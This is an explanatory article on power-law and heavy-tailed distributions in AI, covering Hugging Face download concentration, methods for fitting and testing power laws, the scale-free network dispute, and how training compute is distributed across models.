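# Power-law and heavy-tailed distributions in AI: compute, capability, use and harm

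## What is a power-law distribution?

Many quantities in artificial intelligence are very unequally distributed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed download records from June 2020 to August 2025 for Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing AI models. The site hosted about 1.88 million models at the time of the analysis. Only 2,875 of them, about 0.15%, had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, and these accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

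The average is a poor summary of heavy-tailed data. In its spring review of the site, Hugging Face (2026) put the mean size of a downloaded model in 2025 at 20.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the median at 406 million. The mean was about 51 times the median because a minority of huge models raised it. Human height varies far less. According to Newman's widely used review, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest US city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

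A distribution is heavy-tailed when its tail, the part that covers its largest values, thins out slowly. The best-known example is the power-law distribution, also called the Pareto distribution after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe wealth at the end of the 19th century. Saying that a quantity follows a power law is a much stronger claim than saying it is lopsided, although writers often use the term for any lopsided quantity. A power law has consequences for averages, records and forecasts that lopsidedness alone does not have.

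### The definition

The survival function of a quantity X gives, for each value x, the probability that X exceeds x. A quantity has a power-law distribution if, above some minimum value $x_{\min}$,

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{a}$$

The number $a$ is the tail exponent. If $a = 1$, the chance of exceeding a value halves each time the value doubles. If $a = 2$, each doubling cuts the chance to a quarter of what it was. Extreme values are more common when the exponent is smaller.

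Under a power law, the probability of exceeding a given size falls by the same factor whenever that size doubles, whether from 10 to 20 or from 10 million to 20 million. Newman proves that no other distribution has this property, which is why many authors call power laws "scale-free". On a graph with logarithmic axes, the survival function is a straight line with slope $-a$.

Papers often report the exponent of the probability density (the curve whose area gives probabilities), which equals $a + 1$, rather than the tail exponent $a$. For instance, Newman's figure of 2.30 for the populations of US cities corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.30. Confusing the two is a serious error. Reading 2.30 as the tail exponent would imply a finite variance, when a tail exponent of 1.30 implies an infinite one.

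Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Usually only the tail does, above some minimum value (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007, *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*). Newman's fit for US cities starts at 40,000 inhabitants, so the sizes of smaller towns could follow almost any pattern without affecting it.

### How it compares with other distributions

The table gives the chance that a case is more than 10, 100 or 1,000 times the median under four distributions. The parameters are illustrative. Those for the lognormal and the power law are set so that the largest 20% of cases hold 80% of the total in each.

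| Distribution | Over 10 times the median | Over 100 times | Over 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation equal to the median) | about $10^{-19}$ | under $10^{-2000}$ | under $10^{-200000}$ |
| Exponential | 1 in 1,024 | about $10^{-30}$ | about $10^{-301}$ |
| Lognormal ($\sigma = 1.683$) | 1 in 12 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Power law ($a = 1.16$) | 1 in 29 | 1 in 420 | 1 in 6,000 |

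The normal distribution is the bell curve that fits heights and measurement errors. Even when its spread is very wide, a value ten times the median is practically impossible. The exponential distribution describes, among other things, the waiting time for an event that is equally likely at every moment. Its survival function halves each time the value increases by one median, so a value ten times the median is rare but possible, and one a hundred times the median is practically impossible.

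A lognormal distribution is one whose logarithm follows a normal distribution. Its ordinary variation is multiplicative: cases differ from the median by typical factors, where normally distributed cases differ by typical amounts. The parameter $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Heavy-tailed, in the sense most statisticians use, means that the survival function falls more slowly than any exponential, and both the lognormal and the power law meet that condition. (Some authors keep the term for distributions with infinite variance, which would exclude the lognormal.)

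The last two rows of the table are close. The lognormal gives the higher chance at 10 times the median, and the two nearly agree at 100 times. The power law gives a clearly higher chance only at 1,000 times, where its chance is about eight times the lognormal's. At 10,000 times, the chances are roughly 1 in 87,000 for the power law and 1 in 45 million for the lognormal.

The pattern comes from the slope of the survival function on logarithmic axes, which is $-1.16$ everywhere for this power law. The lognormal's slope steepens from about $-1.1$ at 10 times the median to $-1.8$ at 100 times and $-2.6$ at 1,000 times. A gently bending curve looks much like a straight line over a short stretch, so an analyst whose data stop at 100 times the median could easily mistake one distribution for the other, and would then be wrong by a factor of hundreds about the cases that matter most.

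### What the exponent controls

The largest of $n$ cases drawn from a power law will probably lie near the value that only one case in $n$ exceeds. Setting the survival function equal to $1/n$ and solving for $x$ gives $x_{\min} \times n^{1/a}$. Drawing ten times as many cases therefore makes the largest about 3 times as big when $a = 2$ and about 18 times as big when $a = 0.8$.

That second result is the key to the mean. If the record grows faster than the number of cases, the total grows faster as well, and the average keeps climbing as data accumulate. The formula for the mean is

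$$\text{mean} = \frac{a}{a-1}\, x_{\min} \quad \text{for } a > 1$$

and when $a$ is at most 1 the mean is infinite. Any actual sample still has a finite average, of course. The trouble, as Newman explains, is that this average can come out wildly different the next time someone takes a sample, so it is no guide to anything beyond the data at hand.

The variance is infinite when $a$ is at most 2. When $a$ is between 1 and 2, the mean exists, but the sample variance does not converge as more data is added. Sample averages do converge, but slowly and with occasional jumps when a very large value appears. Error bars based on the standard deviation can be badly misleading.

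Newman's fitted tail exponents include 0.80 for the intensity of wars (battle deaths relative to population), 1.09 for the net worth of the richest Americans, 1.30 for US cities and 2.51 for sales of bestselling books. Newman regards some of his fits as unconfirmed, and the book data cover little more than a factor of ten, so these values are best read as illustrations.

The exponent also fixes how much of the total the largest cases hold. For $a$ above 1, the fraction of cases larger than x is $p = (x_{\min}/x)^a$. Those cases hold a fraction $(x_{\min}/x)^{a-1}$ of the total. Eliminating x between the two expressions gives the top-share formula:

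$$\text{share held by the top fraction } p = p^{\,1 - 1/a}$$

If $a = 1.16$, the power $1 - 1/a$ is about 0.138. Since $0.2^{0.138}$ is about 0.80, the top 20% hold about 80% of the total, which is the "80/20 rule". The same calculation gives about 53% for the top 1% and about 39% for the top 0.1%. The rule also applies within the top 20%, so the top fifth of that group (4% of the whole) holds about 80% of the group's 80%, or 64% of the total.

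| Tail exponent $a$ | Mean | Variance | Share of top 20% | Share of top 1% | Growth of the largest case with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | infinite | infinite | tends to 100% | tends to 100% | 18-fold |
| 1.16 | $7.25\,x_{\min}$ | infinite | 80% | 53% | 7-fold |
| 1.5 | $3\,x_{\min}$ | infinite | 58% | 22% | 5-fold |
| 2 | $2\,x_{\min}$ | infinite | 45% | 10% | 3-fold |
| 3 | $1.5\,x_{\min}$ | finite | 34% | 5% | 2-fold |

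So the 80/20 rule holds for only one exponent, and many power laws are much more equal. At or below $a = 1$ the formula breaks down, because the total has no limit. As the sample grows, the top 1%, or any other top fraction, ends up with nearly everything. American family names come close to this. Their tail exponent is 0.94 in Newman's data, and about 75% of the population share the most common 1% of names.

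### Upper limits

Infinite means occur only in the mathematical model, because real quantities have limits. No training run can use more chips than exist, and no accident can kill more people than are alive. A power law can therefore hold only from $x_{\min}$ up to some ceiling, and the tail may bend well before that ceiling. For example, the sizes of wildfires on US federal land span six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million). Newman thinks they could follow a power law with an exponential cut-off, meaning that the survival function falls much faster beyond a certain size.

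A ceiling makes the mean and variance finite, but not necessarily easy to estimate. For example, a power law with $a = 0.8$, a minimum of 1 and a ceiling of a million has a mean of about 59. Raising the ceiling to a billion raises the mean to about 248, while the median stays at about 2.4. A sample of 1,000 cases would hardly help to tell which ceiling is right, because even if it were a billion, the sample would have less than a 2% chance of containing any value above a million. With an exponent this low, the mean depends largely on the ceiling, which is often what people know least about.

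### Distributions and scaling laws

AI researchers also use "power law" when describing scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted relation between two quantities, such as a model's error and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). The fitted curve is often a power law, in which error is proportional to compute raised to a small negative exponent. The curve predicts a model's error at a given level of compute, whereas a distribution of training compute shows how many models developers train at each level.

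The same ambiguity exists in physics. In Newton's law of gravity, force is proportional to one over the square of distance. This is a power law in form, but Newman leaves it out of his review because it is not a statistical distribution.

Neither kind of power law implies the other. If every developer trained models of the same size, compute would be distributed equally, but a scaling law could still correctly predict how a larger model would perform. Conversely, download counts could follow an exact power-law distribution without having a fixed relation to any other quantity.

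Even where both kinds of power law hold, inequality in one quantity need not produce similar inequality in the other. Suppose, with an invented exponent, that error is proportional to compute to the power of $-0.05$. A model with a million times the compute of another would then have only half the error. A straight line on logarithmic axes may show either kind of power law, so a reader has to check whether the axes plot one quantity against how often it occurs or against another quantity.

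### Why high concentration does not prove a power law

Studies of inequality in AI often use two summary measures, the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all cases are equal, to 1, when one case has everything. It is calculated by ranking the cases from smallest to largest and plotting the cumulative share of the total against the cumulative share of cases. Perfect equality gives a diagonal line, and the Gini coefficient is twice the area between that line and the curve. The HHI is the sum of the squared market shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal firms, though some authors multiply it by 10,000. Squaring makes small shares negligible, so the HHI mostly reflects the largest participants, while the Gini coefficient, as Longpre and colleagues note, reflects the whole distribution.

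The Gini coefficient and the HHI can point in opposite directions on the same data. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman looked at the 3,000 most-downloaded models on the site on 9 July 2026. The leading model had 9.1% of the sample's downloads, the top 10 had 24.8%, the top 100 had 53.4% and the top 500 had 79.1%. Friedman gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.78, which means downloads are very unequal. But no single model dominates, so the HHI is only about 0.012 if downloads are even within each of those bands, a level that economists would associate with a market of many competitors.

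The Gini coefficient also depends on which cases the analyst counts. Adding 27,000 models with no downloads to Friedman's 3,000 raises it from 0.78 to about 0.98 but leaves the HHI unchanged. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face and excluded recent and very small ones. Of the 967,002 that remained, only 66,909 had two or more likes. A Gini coefficient for likes would depend heavily on whether it included the other 93%.

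Neither measure identifies the shape of the distribution. The lognormal and the power law in the first table both give 80% of the total to the top 20%, and their Gini coefficients are 0.77 and 0.76. But the top 1% holds 26% of the total in the lognormal and 53% in the power law. Newman lists several highly skewed real quantities that do not appear to follow power laws. One is the abundance of North American bird species, which spans more than five orders of magnitude and is probably lognormal.

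Friedman is wise to call the Hugging Face downloads only "power-law-like". Under an exact power law, the top-share formula should give roughly the same exponent for the top 10 models as for the top 500. This should hold even if the data include only the most downloaded models, since the top of a power law is itself a power law with the same exponent. But Friedman's shares imply an exponent of about 1.32 from the top 10 models, 1.23 from the top 100 and 1.15 from the top 500. The formula assumes an unlimited population, so with 3,000 models all three values are somewhat too high, but the exponent still falls after correcting for that. The curve seems to bend, much as a lognormal or a power law with a cut-off would.

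Claims of power laws have a long history of going beyond the evidence. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that new claims keep appearing while recent work questions how common power laws are. When Clauset and colleagues re-examined 24 data sets that other researchers had taken to follow power laws, they could rule out a power law for some of them. They needed the individual values and a formal test against rival distributions to do this; a Gini coefficient or a top share would not have been enough.

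## How can one tell whether data follow a power law?

The traditional test, which goes back to Pareto, is to plot a histogram on logarithmic axes, look for a straight line and take its slope as the exponent. But other distributions can look just as straight over a limited range. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all with a minimum of 15, and all three plots looked roughly straight.

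The slope is unreliable even when the data follow a power law. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen drew 50 samples of 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5 and estimated the exponent from each sample. Fitting a straight line to the full histogram gave 0.59 on average, and grouping the values into bins of increasing width first gave 0.78. Both errors are serious because a tail exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean, while the true distribution has a finite one.

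The trouble comes from the far tail, where most values never occur in a sample of 10,000 and the rest usually occur once. The right-hand side of the histogram therefore flattens into a row of single cases, and ordinary regression gives each of these points as much weight as a point on the left that represents thousands of cases.

Fitting a line to the survival function works better, but its error bars are far too small. In one simulation by Clauset and colleagues, again with a true exponent of 1.5, this method gave 1.57 with a reported standard error of 0.006, so the estimate was more than 11 standard errors from the true value. Regression assumes that the points vary independently, but neighbouring points on a survival function share most of their cases. A high $R^2$ (the share of variance that the line accounts for) doesn't show that the data follow a power law either, because a lognormal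 can also produce one.

Rankings, such as lists of the most-downloaded models, need particular care. In *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law*, Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2019) simulated ranked data and found that fitting the ranks did not work, even with good statistical methods. Fitting the distribution of sizes instead recovered the exponents, though sometimes with a bias.

### The procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

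Most careful studies now use the procedure that Clauset and colleagues set out in 2007. The first step is to choose $x_{\min}$. For each candidate value, the analyst fits a power law to the data above it and measures the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, $D$, which is the largest vertical gap between the survival function of those data and that of the fitted law. The analyst then chooses the candidate with the smallest $D$. Setting $x_{\min}$ too low biases the exponent by including data that do not follow the power law, while setting it too high discards usable data. In simulations, the method estimated $x_{\min}$ accurately when about 1,000 or more values lay above it.

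Next comes the exponent. The maximum likelihood estimate is the exponent that makes the observed data most probable:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{n}{\sum \ln(x_i/x_{\min})}$$

where $n$ is the number of values at or above $x_{\min}$. The formula has a simple basis. If x follows a power law, then $\ln(x/x_{\min})$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/a$, so the estimate is one divided by the average logarithm. Its standard error is about $\hat{a}/\sqrt{n}$. In the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, maximum likelihood gave 1.50 on average, with little scatter.

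Suppose the data are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with $x_{\min} = 1$. Their logarithms are 0, 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 2.77, which add up to 6.93. The estimate is $5/6.93 = 0.72$, and the standard error is about $0.72/\sqrt{5} = 0.32$. That error formula is meant for large samples. For these five values, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 1.48, which is too wide to determine whether the mean is finite. The estimate also depends on $x_{\min}$. Raising $x_{\min}$ to 4 leaves three values and doubles the estimate to 1.44.

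The formula assumes continuous quantities and can be badly wrong for counts such as downloads or citations. On simulated whole numbers with a true exponent of 1.5 and a minimum of 1, it gave an exponent of 3.46. Replacing $x_{\min}$ with $x_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}$ makes it accurate to about 1% once $x_{\min}$ is at least 6. For smaller values of $x_{\min}$, the analyst needs the exact method for whole numbers, which requires a computer.

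An exponent alone says nothing about whether the power law fits, because the formula returns a number for any data. The third part of the procedure therefore tests the fit:

1. Generate a large number of artificial data sets, with values above $x_{\min}$ drawn from the fitted power law and values below it drawn at random from the real data.
2. Fit each artificial data set in the same way as the real one, including the choice of $x_{\min}$, and record its gap $D$.
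3. Calculate the p-value, which is the fraction of artificial data sets with a larger gap than the real data.

About 2,500 artificial data sets give a p-value accurate to two decimal places. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.

The last part compares the power law with rivals such as the lognormal, the exponential, the stretched exponential (a variant that can fall more slowly) and a power law with an exponential cut-off. The analyst fits each rival to the same values above $x_{\min}$ and calculates the log-likelihood ratio

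$$R = \sum \left[\ln p_{\text{power law}}(x_i) - \ln p_{\text{rival}}(x_i)\right]$$

A positive $R$ favours the power law and a negative one favours the alternative. Chance alone can push $R$ either way, so the test has its own p-value, and the sign of $R$ is trustworthy only if this p-value is small. The comparison is also only relative, so the better distribution may still fit poorly. For example, the power law fitted the sizes of files sent over the web better than the lognormal, the exponential and the stretched exponential did, and adding a cut-off did not improve the fit. But the power law failed the test of fit, so none of these distributions described the data well.

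The five values above easily pass the test of fit. Their largest gap from the fitted power law is 0.23, and most samples of five from a true power law would show a larger gap. But a lognormal restricted to values above 1 fits slightly better, making the values about 1.5 times as probable as the power law does, and five values are too few to choose between the two.

### Reading the p-value

In the test of fit, a small p-value is evidence against the power law, because the null hypothesis is that the data follow one. Many researchers are used to welcoming a small p-value, since their null hypothesis is usually something they hope to refute, such as a drug having no effect. *Recovering Structural Organization in Noisy Correlation Networks* (2026) correctly treats a power law as plausible only when p is above 0.1.

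Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, appear to have interpreted the test result backwards. They studied losses from attacks on decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on blockchains). For 601 attacks that emergency controls might have contained, they report a gap of $D = 0.150$, a p-value below 0.001 and an exponent of about 1.33, which they take as confirmation of a power law. But the usual null hypothesis is that the data follow a power law, and a p-value this low would reject that hypothesis.

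Elem and Talmon do not state their null hypothesis, their $x_{\min}$ or any rival distribution, so the p-value alone leaves some doubt. The size of the gap is much stronger evidence. Goldstein and colleagues calculated that a true power law with 500 observations produces a gap above 0.055 only once in 1,000 samples. Their table is for whole numbers, but the limits for continuous data are similar. A gap of 0.150 would be unremarkable only in a sample of a few dozen or fewer. The losses are concentrated, with fewer than 50 incidents accounting for about 80% of the total, but the reported test is evidence against a power law.

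A large p-value does not prove that the data follow a power law either. Another distribution may fit just as well, and a small sample may contain too little information to reject a power law even if it is wrong.

### How many data sets pass

Clauset and colleagues re-examined 24 data sets, and 17 passed the test of fit to a power law. The seven that failed included earthquakes, wildfires, links to websites and the net worth of the richest Americans. Newman gives an exponent of 1.09 for wealth, but by this test the wealth data do not follow a power law.

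Smaller data sets passed more often. All nine with fewer than 300 values above $x_{\min}$ passed, whereas seven of the 15 larger ones failed. Of the five with more than 5,000 such values, only telephone calls passed. Real data probably always differ a little from an exact power law, and a test on a large enough sample will detect the difference.

The power law did less well when compared with other distributions. Clauset and colleagues considered it truly convincing in only one case, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, and even there the likelihood ratio against the lognormal was inconclusive (p = 0.69). Of the 24 data sets, they could rule out a lognormal only for web file sizes, which the power law had also failed to fit.

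If data do follow a power law, about 50 values are enough for a reasonable estimate of the exponent, but establishing that they follow one takes far more. In the simulations by Clauset and colleagues, samples of 100 or fewer could not separate a power law from a lognormal or even from an exponential. Virkar and Clauset (2012), in *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*, ran a similar experiment on data grouped into ranges. About 200 values or fewer were enough to decide against the power law when the data came from a lognormal with $\sigma = 2$, but it took about 20,000 to decide reliably in its favour when they came from a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5.

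The two numbers differ so much because a lognormal can be arbitrarily close to a power law. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) explains that the power law is a limiting case of the lognormal restricted to values above a minimum. Data can rule out lognormals that bend noticeably, but never those close to the limit. For example, the lognormal and power law with the same 80/20 split are hard to tell apart with 20,000 cases, because the power law would produce about three values more than 1,000 times the median and the lognormal would most likely produce none.

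The figures of 200 and 20,000 depend on the exponents that Virkar and Clauset chose, and a flatter lognormal would be harder to detect. As a rough guide, a few hundred values may be enough to reject a power law, but showing that a power law fits better than a lognormal can take tens of thousands.

Whether data follow a power law matters more for some purposes than for others. An engineer deciding how much capacity a network needs may only have to know that traffic is heavy-tailed. But someone estimating the chance of an event larger than any on record has to choose between distributions that may fit the existing data equally well.

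### The dispute over scale-free networks

The longest argument about these methods concerns networks. The degree of a node is its number of links, and a network is scale-free if its degrees follow a power law. For nearly 20 years, many network scientists believed that most real networks were scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied the procedure to 927 network data sets, more than half of them biological. Only 4% met the strictest criteria for evidence of a power law, and about 52% met the loosest, which required only that no rival distribution beat the power law in at least half of the graphs derived from a data set. A network could meet that condition even if the power law fitted badly.

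Some of the severity comes from the definition. The two strictest categories require a tail exponent between 1 and 2, so an exact power law with an exponent of 2.5 would not qualify. Critics mostly objected to the requirement that the data follow the formula exactly above $x_{\min}$. Voitalov and colleagues count a network as scale-free if its survival function approaches a power law at very high degrees, whatever its shape at lower ones, and they argued that scale-free networks are not rare by that standard. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) adds that part of a scale-free network is not itself strictly scale-free, which matters because many data sets record only part of a network.

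*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) uses a different test, from physics. The researchers take random subsets of a network's nodes and check whether the degree distributions of the smaller networks fall on a single curve after rescaling for size. If they do, the bend in the tail probably comes from the network's limited size. Many of the networks passed. The paper also notes that the usual tests assume independent data, so correlations between the degrees of linked nodes can make them wrongly reject a power law. *Scale-freeness under node removal* (2026) also uses this approach.

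Both sides have a point, because they are testing different claims. Broido and Clauset show that an exact power law seldom describes the observed degrees. Their critics claim that the tail tends towards a power law. This is more realistic but much harder to refute, because any finite data set is compatible with a tail that starts to follow a power law just beyond the largest observed value. The limiting power law helps predict extremes only if the data reach the region where it holds.

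The fitted exponents can also depend heavily on details of the fitting method. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, 2026) refits 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection. Since degrees are whole numbers, many nodes tie at the minimum chosen for the fit, and a common version of the method may keep only some of them. In 9.9% of the sequences, the number of tied nodes kept could move the tail exponent across 2, which changes whether the fitted distribution has finite variance. For one network of scientific co-authors, restricting the range of candidate minimums cut the exponent from 6.05 to 3.02. Wang also proves that, in two standard network models, choosing the minimum automatically leaves a bias about as large as the sampling error. The usual standard errors do not account for this bias.

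### Common faults in AI data

The standard errors and tests above assume that the values are independent draws from one distribution and that the sample represents it fairly. AI data often break these assumptions.

Many databases include only notable models. The widely used database from the research organisation Epoch AI, for example, includes models that meet criteria such as many citations, high cost or wide use. Large models are more likely to qualify, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. If the chance of including a model of size $x$ is proportional to $x^b$, a power law with tail exponent $a$ will appear in the database with exponent $a - b$. If $a = 1.5$ and the chance grows with the square root of size, the database will show an exponent of 1, and a finite mean will appear infinite. A test of fit would not detect this distortion, since the selected data still follow a power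 law. The distortion disappears above the size at which the database includes every model, so the best remedy is to set $x_{\min}$ at that size, if it is known.

Undisclosed values usually have the opposite effect. Developers may keep figures for their largest models secret, and leaving those models out makes the tail look lighter. If the 16 were missing from the five values above, the estimate would rise from 0.72 to 0.96. An analyst who knows that the missing value exceeds 8 can add $\ln 8$ to the sum of logarithms without counting the case in $n$. This gives 0.64, which is much closer to the estimate from the full data. Outside estimates can also replace the secret figures, but their errors add to the spread of the data.

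Samples of a few dozen values are common, especially for accidents and frontier models. With 30 values above $x_{\min}$ and an estimated exponent of 1.2, the standard error is about 0.22 and the 95% interval is roughly 0.8 to 1.6. Such a sample is too small to show whether the mean is finite, and the test of fit will probably not reject a power law, whatever distribution the data came from.

Analysts often pool data from several years to get a larger sample. When typical sizes grow several-fold each year, the pooled values spread over many orders of magnitude even if models within each year are nearly the same size. A power-law test may then reflect growth over time more than differences between models from the same year. Analysing each year separately avoids this, but often leaves only a few dozen values per year.

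## How are training compute and model size distributed?

Training compute has grown too fast for analysts to pool several years of data safely. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models rose about 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a typical 2023 model used nearly 5,000 times the compute of a typical 2017 model. Analysts can learn more from how developers' compute is spread across the models of a single year.

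### Which models the data include

The main public source is Epoch AI's database, which Epoch says covers more than 3,500 models. Most studies of compute use only the notable ones. A model is notable if it has over 1,000 citations, cost over \$1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, advanced the state of the art or has clear historical importance. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) also defines frontier models, which were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and large-scale models, which used at least $10^{23}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute).

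Notable models are a minority even among large ones. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP by May 2025. Only 156 of these were notable, and 84 of those had a compute estimate. An analysis limited to notable models with compute estimates therefore covered about a quarter of the models above $10^{23}$ FLOP.

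Epoch's database covers the largest models best. A training run near the frontier usually costs more than a million dollars and often sets a benchmark record, so the model qualifies for inclusion immediately, while a smaller model may need years to collect 1,000 citations. Because of this delay, the database also undercounts recent models. It leaves out models that developers never reveal, and Epoch's counts treat a base model and its later versions as one. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3.

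### How compute is divided among models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 to study how each year's training compute was divided. They left out 2024 because the data looked incomplete, especially for small models. For each year, they calculated the fraction of all training compute that went into models up to a given size, where size means training compute rather than parameters. On logarithmic axes the result was close to a straight line in every year:

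$$A(m) = \left(\frac{m}{M}\right)^k$$

Here $A(m)$ is the share of the year's compute used by models of size $m$ or less, $M$ is the size of the year's largest model, and $k$ is the allocation gradient. The line has to pass through 100% at $m = M$, so the only number to fit is $k$, which ranged from about 0.9 to 1.1.

A value of 1 means each tenfold decrease in training compute cuts the cumulative share tenfold. In 2021, for instance, models trained with up to $10^{22}$ FLOP used about 1% of the compute, and those trained with up to $10^{21}$ FLOP used about 0.1%.

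The table shows Kumar and Manning's division for 2023, when the largest model by training compute was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The last column is calculated from their totals, as explained below.

| Size of model (FLOP) | Total compute of these models (FLOP) | Share of the year's compute | Implied number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{24}$ to $5 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.22 \times 10^{26}$ | 90% | 6 |
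| $5 \times 10^{23}$ to $5 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.16 \times 10^{25}$ | 8.6% | 6 |
| $5 \times 10^{22}$ to $5 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.36 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.0% | 7 |
| $5 \times 10^{21}$ to $5 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.43 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.11% | 7 |
| $5 \times 10^{20}$ to $5 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.51 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.011% | 8 |

(The shares for the three smallest classes are 100 times those printed in the paper, which gives fractions there but labels them as percentages. The FLOP totals are consistent with the shares above.)

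So models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the compute. This share changes little with $k$, from 87% at $k = 0.9$ to 92% at $k = 1.1$.

### What the fit implies about the number of models

The fit describes compute, but simple arithmetic turns it into a distribution of models. Let $T$ be the year's total training compute. Differentiating $A(m)$ gives the compute used by models of about size $m$, which is proportional to $m^{k-1}$. Each of those models uses $m$, so dividing by $m$ gives the density of models:

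$$n(m) = \frac{kT}{M^k}\, m^{k-2} \quad \text{for } m \le M$$

If $k = 1$, the density is proportional to $1/m$, and every tenfold range of sizes below the cutoff $M$ contains the same number of models. For example, there are as many models between $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOP as between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$. Each tenfold range has about 26% more models than the one above it if $k = 0.9$, and about 21% fewer if $k = 1.1$.

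Even when each class contains the same number of models, compute is very unequally distributed, because the models in each class are ten times as large as those in the class below. If a large population is spread evenly over five such classes, the top 20% of models use 90% of the compute, which is more lopsided than the 80/20 rule. But the top 1% use only 11%, because they are all close to the maximum size. In a Pareto distribution where the top 20% also use 90% (a tail exponent of about 1.07), the top 1% would use 74%.

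The number of models in each class depends on the largest-model share, $s = M/T$, the fraction of the year's training compute that went into the largest run. For $k = 1$, integrating the density from $M/10$ to $M$ gives

$$\text{models within a factor of ten of the largest} = \frac{\ln 10}{s} \approx \frac{2.3}{s}$$

The numerator stays between 2.26 and 2.33 for all $k$ from 0.9 to 1.1. So $k$ determines how compute is split between size classes, while $s$ determines how many models share it. About five models would be near the top with $s = 0.5$, and about 46 with $s = 0.05$. In Kumar and Manning's invented example, cutting the share from 50% to 5% similarly raises the number of models in each class from 5 to 56. Their numbers differ slightly because they use a lower average size for each class.

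### Comparing the formula with the record

The largest model's share has varied a lot. It was about 46% in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and 15% in 2022, when the largest model was Google's Minerva. It was 37% in 2023, based on the totals above, and about 10% in 2024, based on incomplete data.

| Year | Largest-model share | Number predicted by $2.3/s$ | Number observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 46% | 5 | 7 |
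| 2021 | no figure stated | – | 19 |
| 2022 | 15% | 15 | 16 |
| 2023 | 37% | 6 | 11 |

The formula gets the order of the years right and is very close for 2022, but it is too low for 2020 and 2023, partly because the two columns measure slightly different things. The formula compares models with the largest of the whole year, while the observed counts appear to compare them with the record at some earlier point. For 2021, Kumar and Manning's other tables imply that only seven models exceeded $10^{23}$ FLOP and that three of these exceeded $10^{24}$, so at most seven could have been within a factor of ten of the year's largest. The observed 19 must therefore include models that were close to an earlier and lower record, probably GPT-3's $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. This way of counting includes more models when the record jumps during a year.

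It is fairer to compare counts at fixed levels of compute. For $k = 1$, the number of models larger than $m$ is $\ln(M/m)/s$. For 2023 this predicts 4.3 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, 10.6 above $10^{24}$ and 16.8 above $10^{23}$. Kumar and Manning's cumulative counts rose by 4, 11 and 25. The predictions are close at the two higher levels, but the formula gives only about six models between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, compared with 14 in the data. Smaller models seem to be more common than a flat distribution implies.

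The missing models would add to the difference. Kumar and Manning acknowledge this bias and suggest lowering $k$ to correct for it. They try ranges of 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.7, but say the right adjustment is unclear. Epoch's counts allow a rough estimate. Suppose the database has equal numbers of models in each factor of ten of training compute, and the chance of including a model is proportional to a power of its training compute, reaching 1 at $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok-3. For the database to contain 84 of 324 models above $10^{23}$ FLOP, the true $k$ would have to be about 0.7.

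This calculation pools models from several years, so it is only a guide. With $k = 0.7$, the number of models doubles with each tenfold decrease in size, and the top class accounts for 80% of the compute instead of 90%. Compute is still very concentrated in large models, but the equal numbers in each class would largely result from which models the database includes.

### Is the distribution a power law?

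Below the cutoff, the density of models is a power of $m$. When $k$ is less than 1, this density has the same form as a Pareto density with tail exponent $a = 1 - k$, which is 0.1 for $k = 0.9$ and 0.3 for $k = 0.7$. When $k$ is 1 or more, no Pareto distribution corresponds to it, because $a$ would be zero or negative.

Kumar and Manning's curve must reach 100% at the largest model in the sample, so it would appear to have a cutoff even if compute followed a Pareto distribution with no upper limit. The largest model's share of compute helps to distinguish a real cutoff from an apparent one. When a Pareto distribution has a tail exponent $a$ below 1, the total of a large sample is on average $1/(1-a)$ times its largest value. For $a = 0.1$, the total would average only 1.11 times the largest run, so one run would typically use about 90% of the year's compute. For $a = 0.3$, the share would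 be around 70%. The actual shares of 15% to 46% are much lower, which means that more models are bunched near the maximum than an unlimited Pareto distribution with these exponents would produce.

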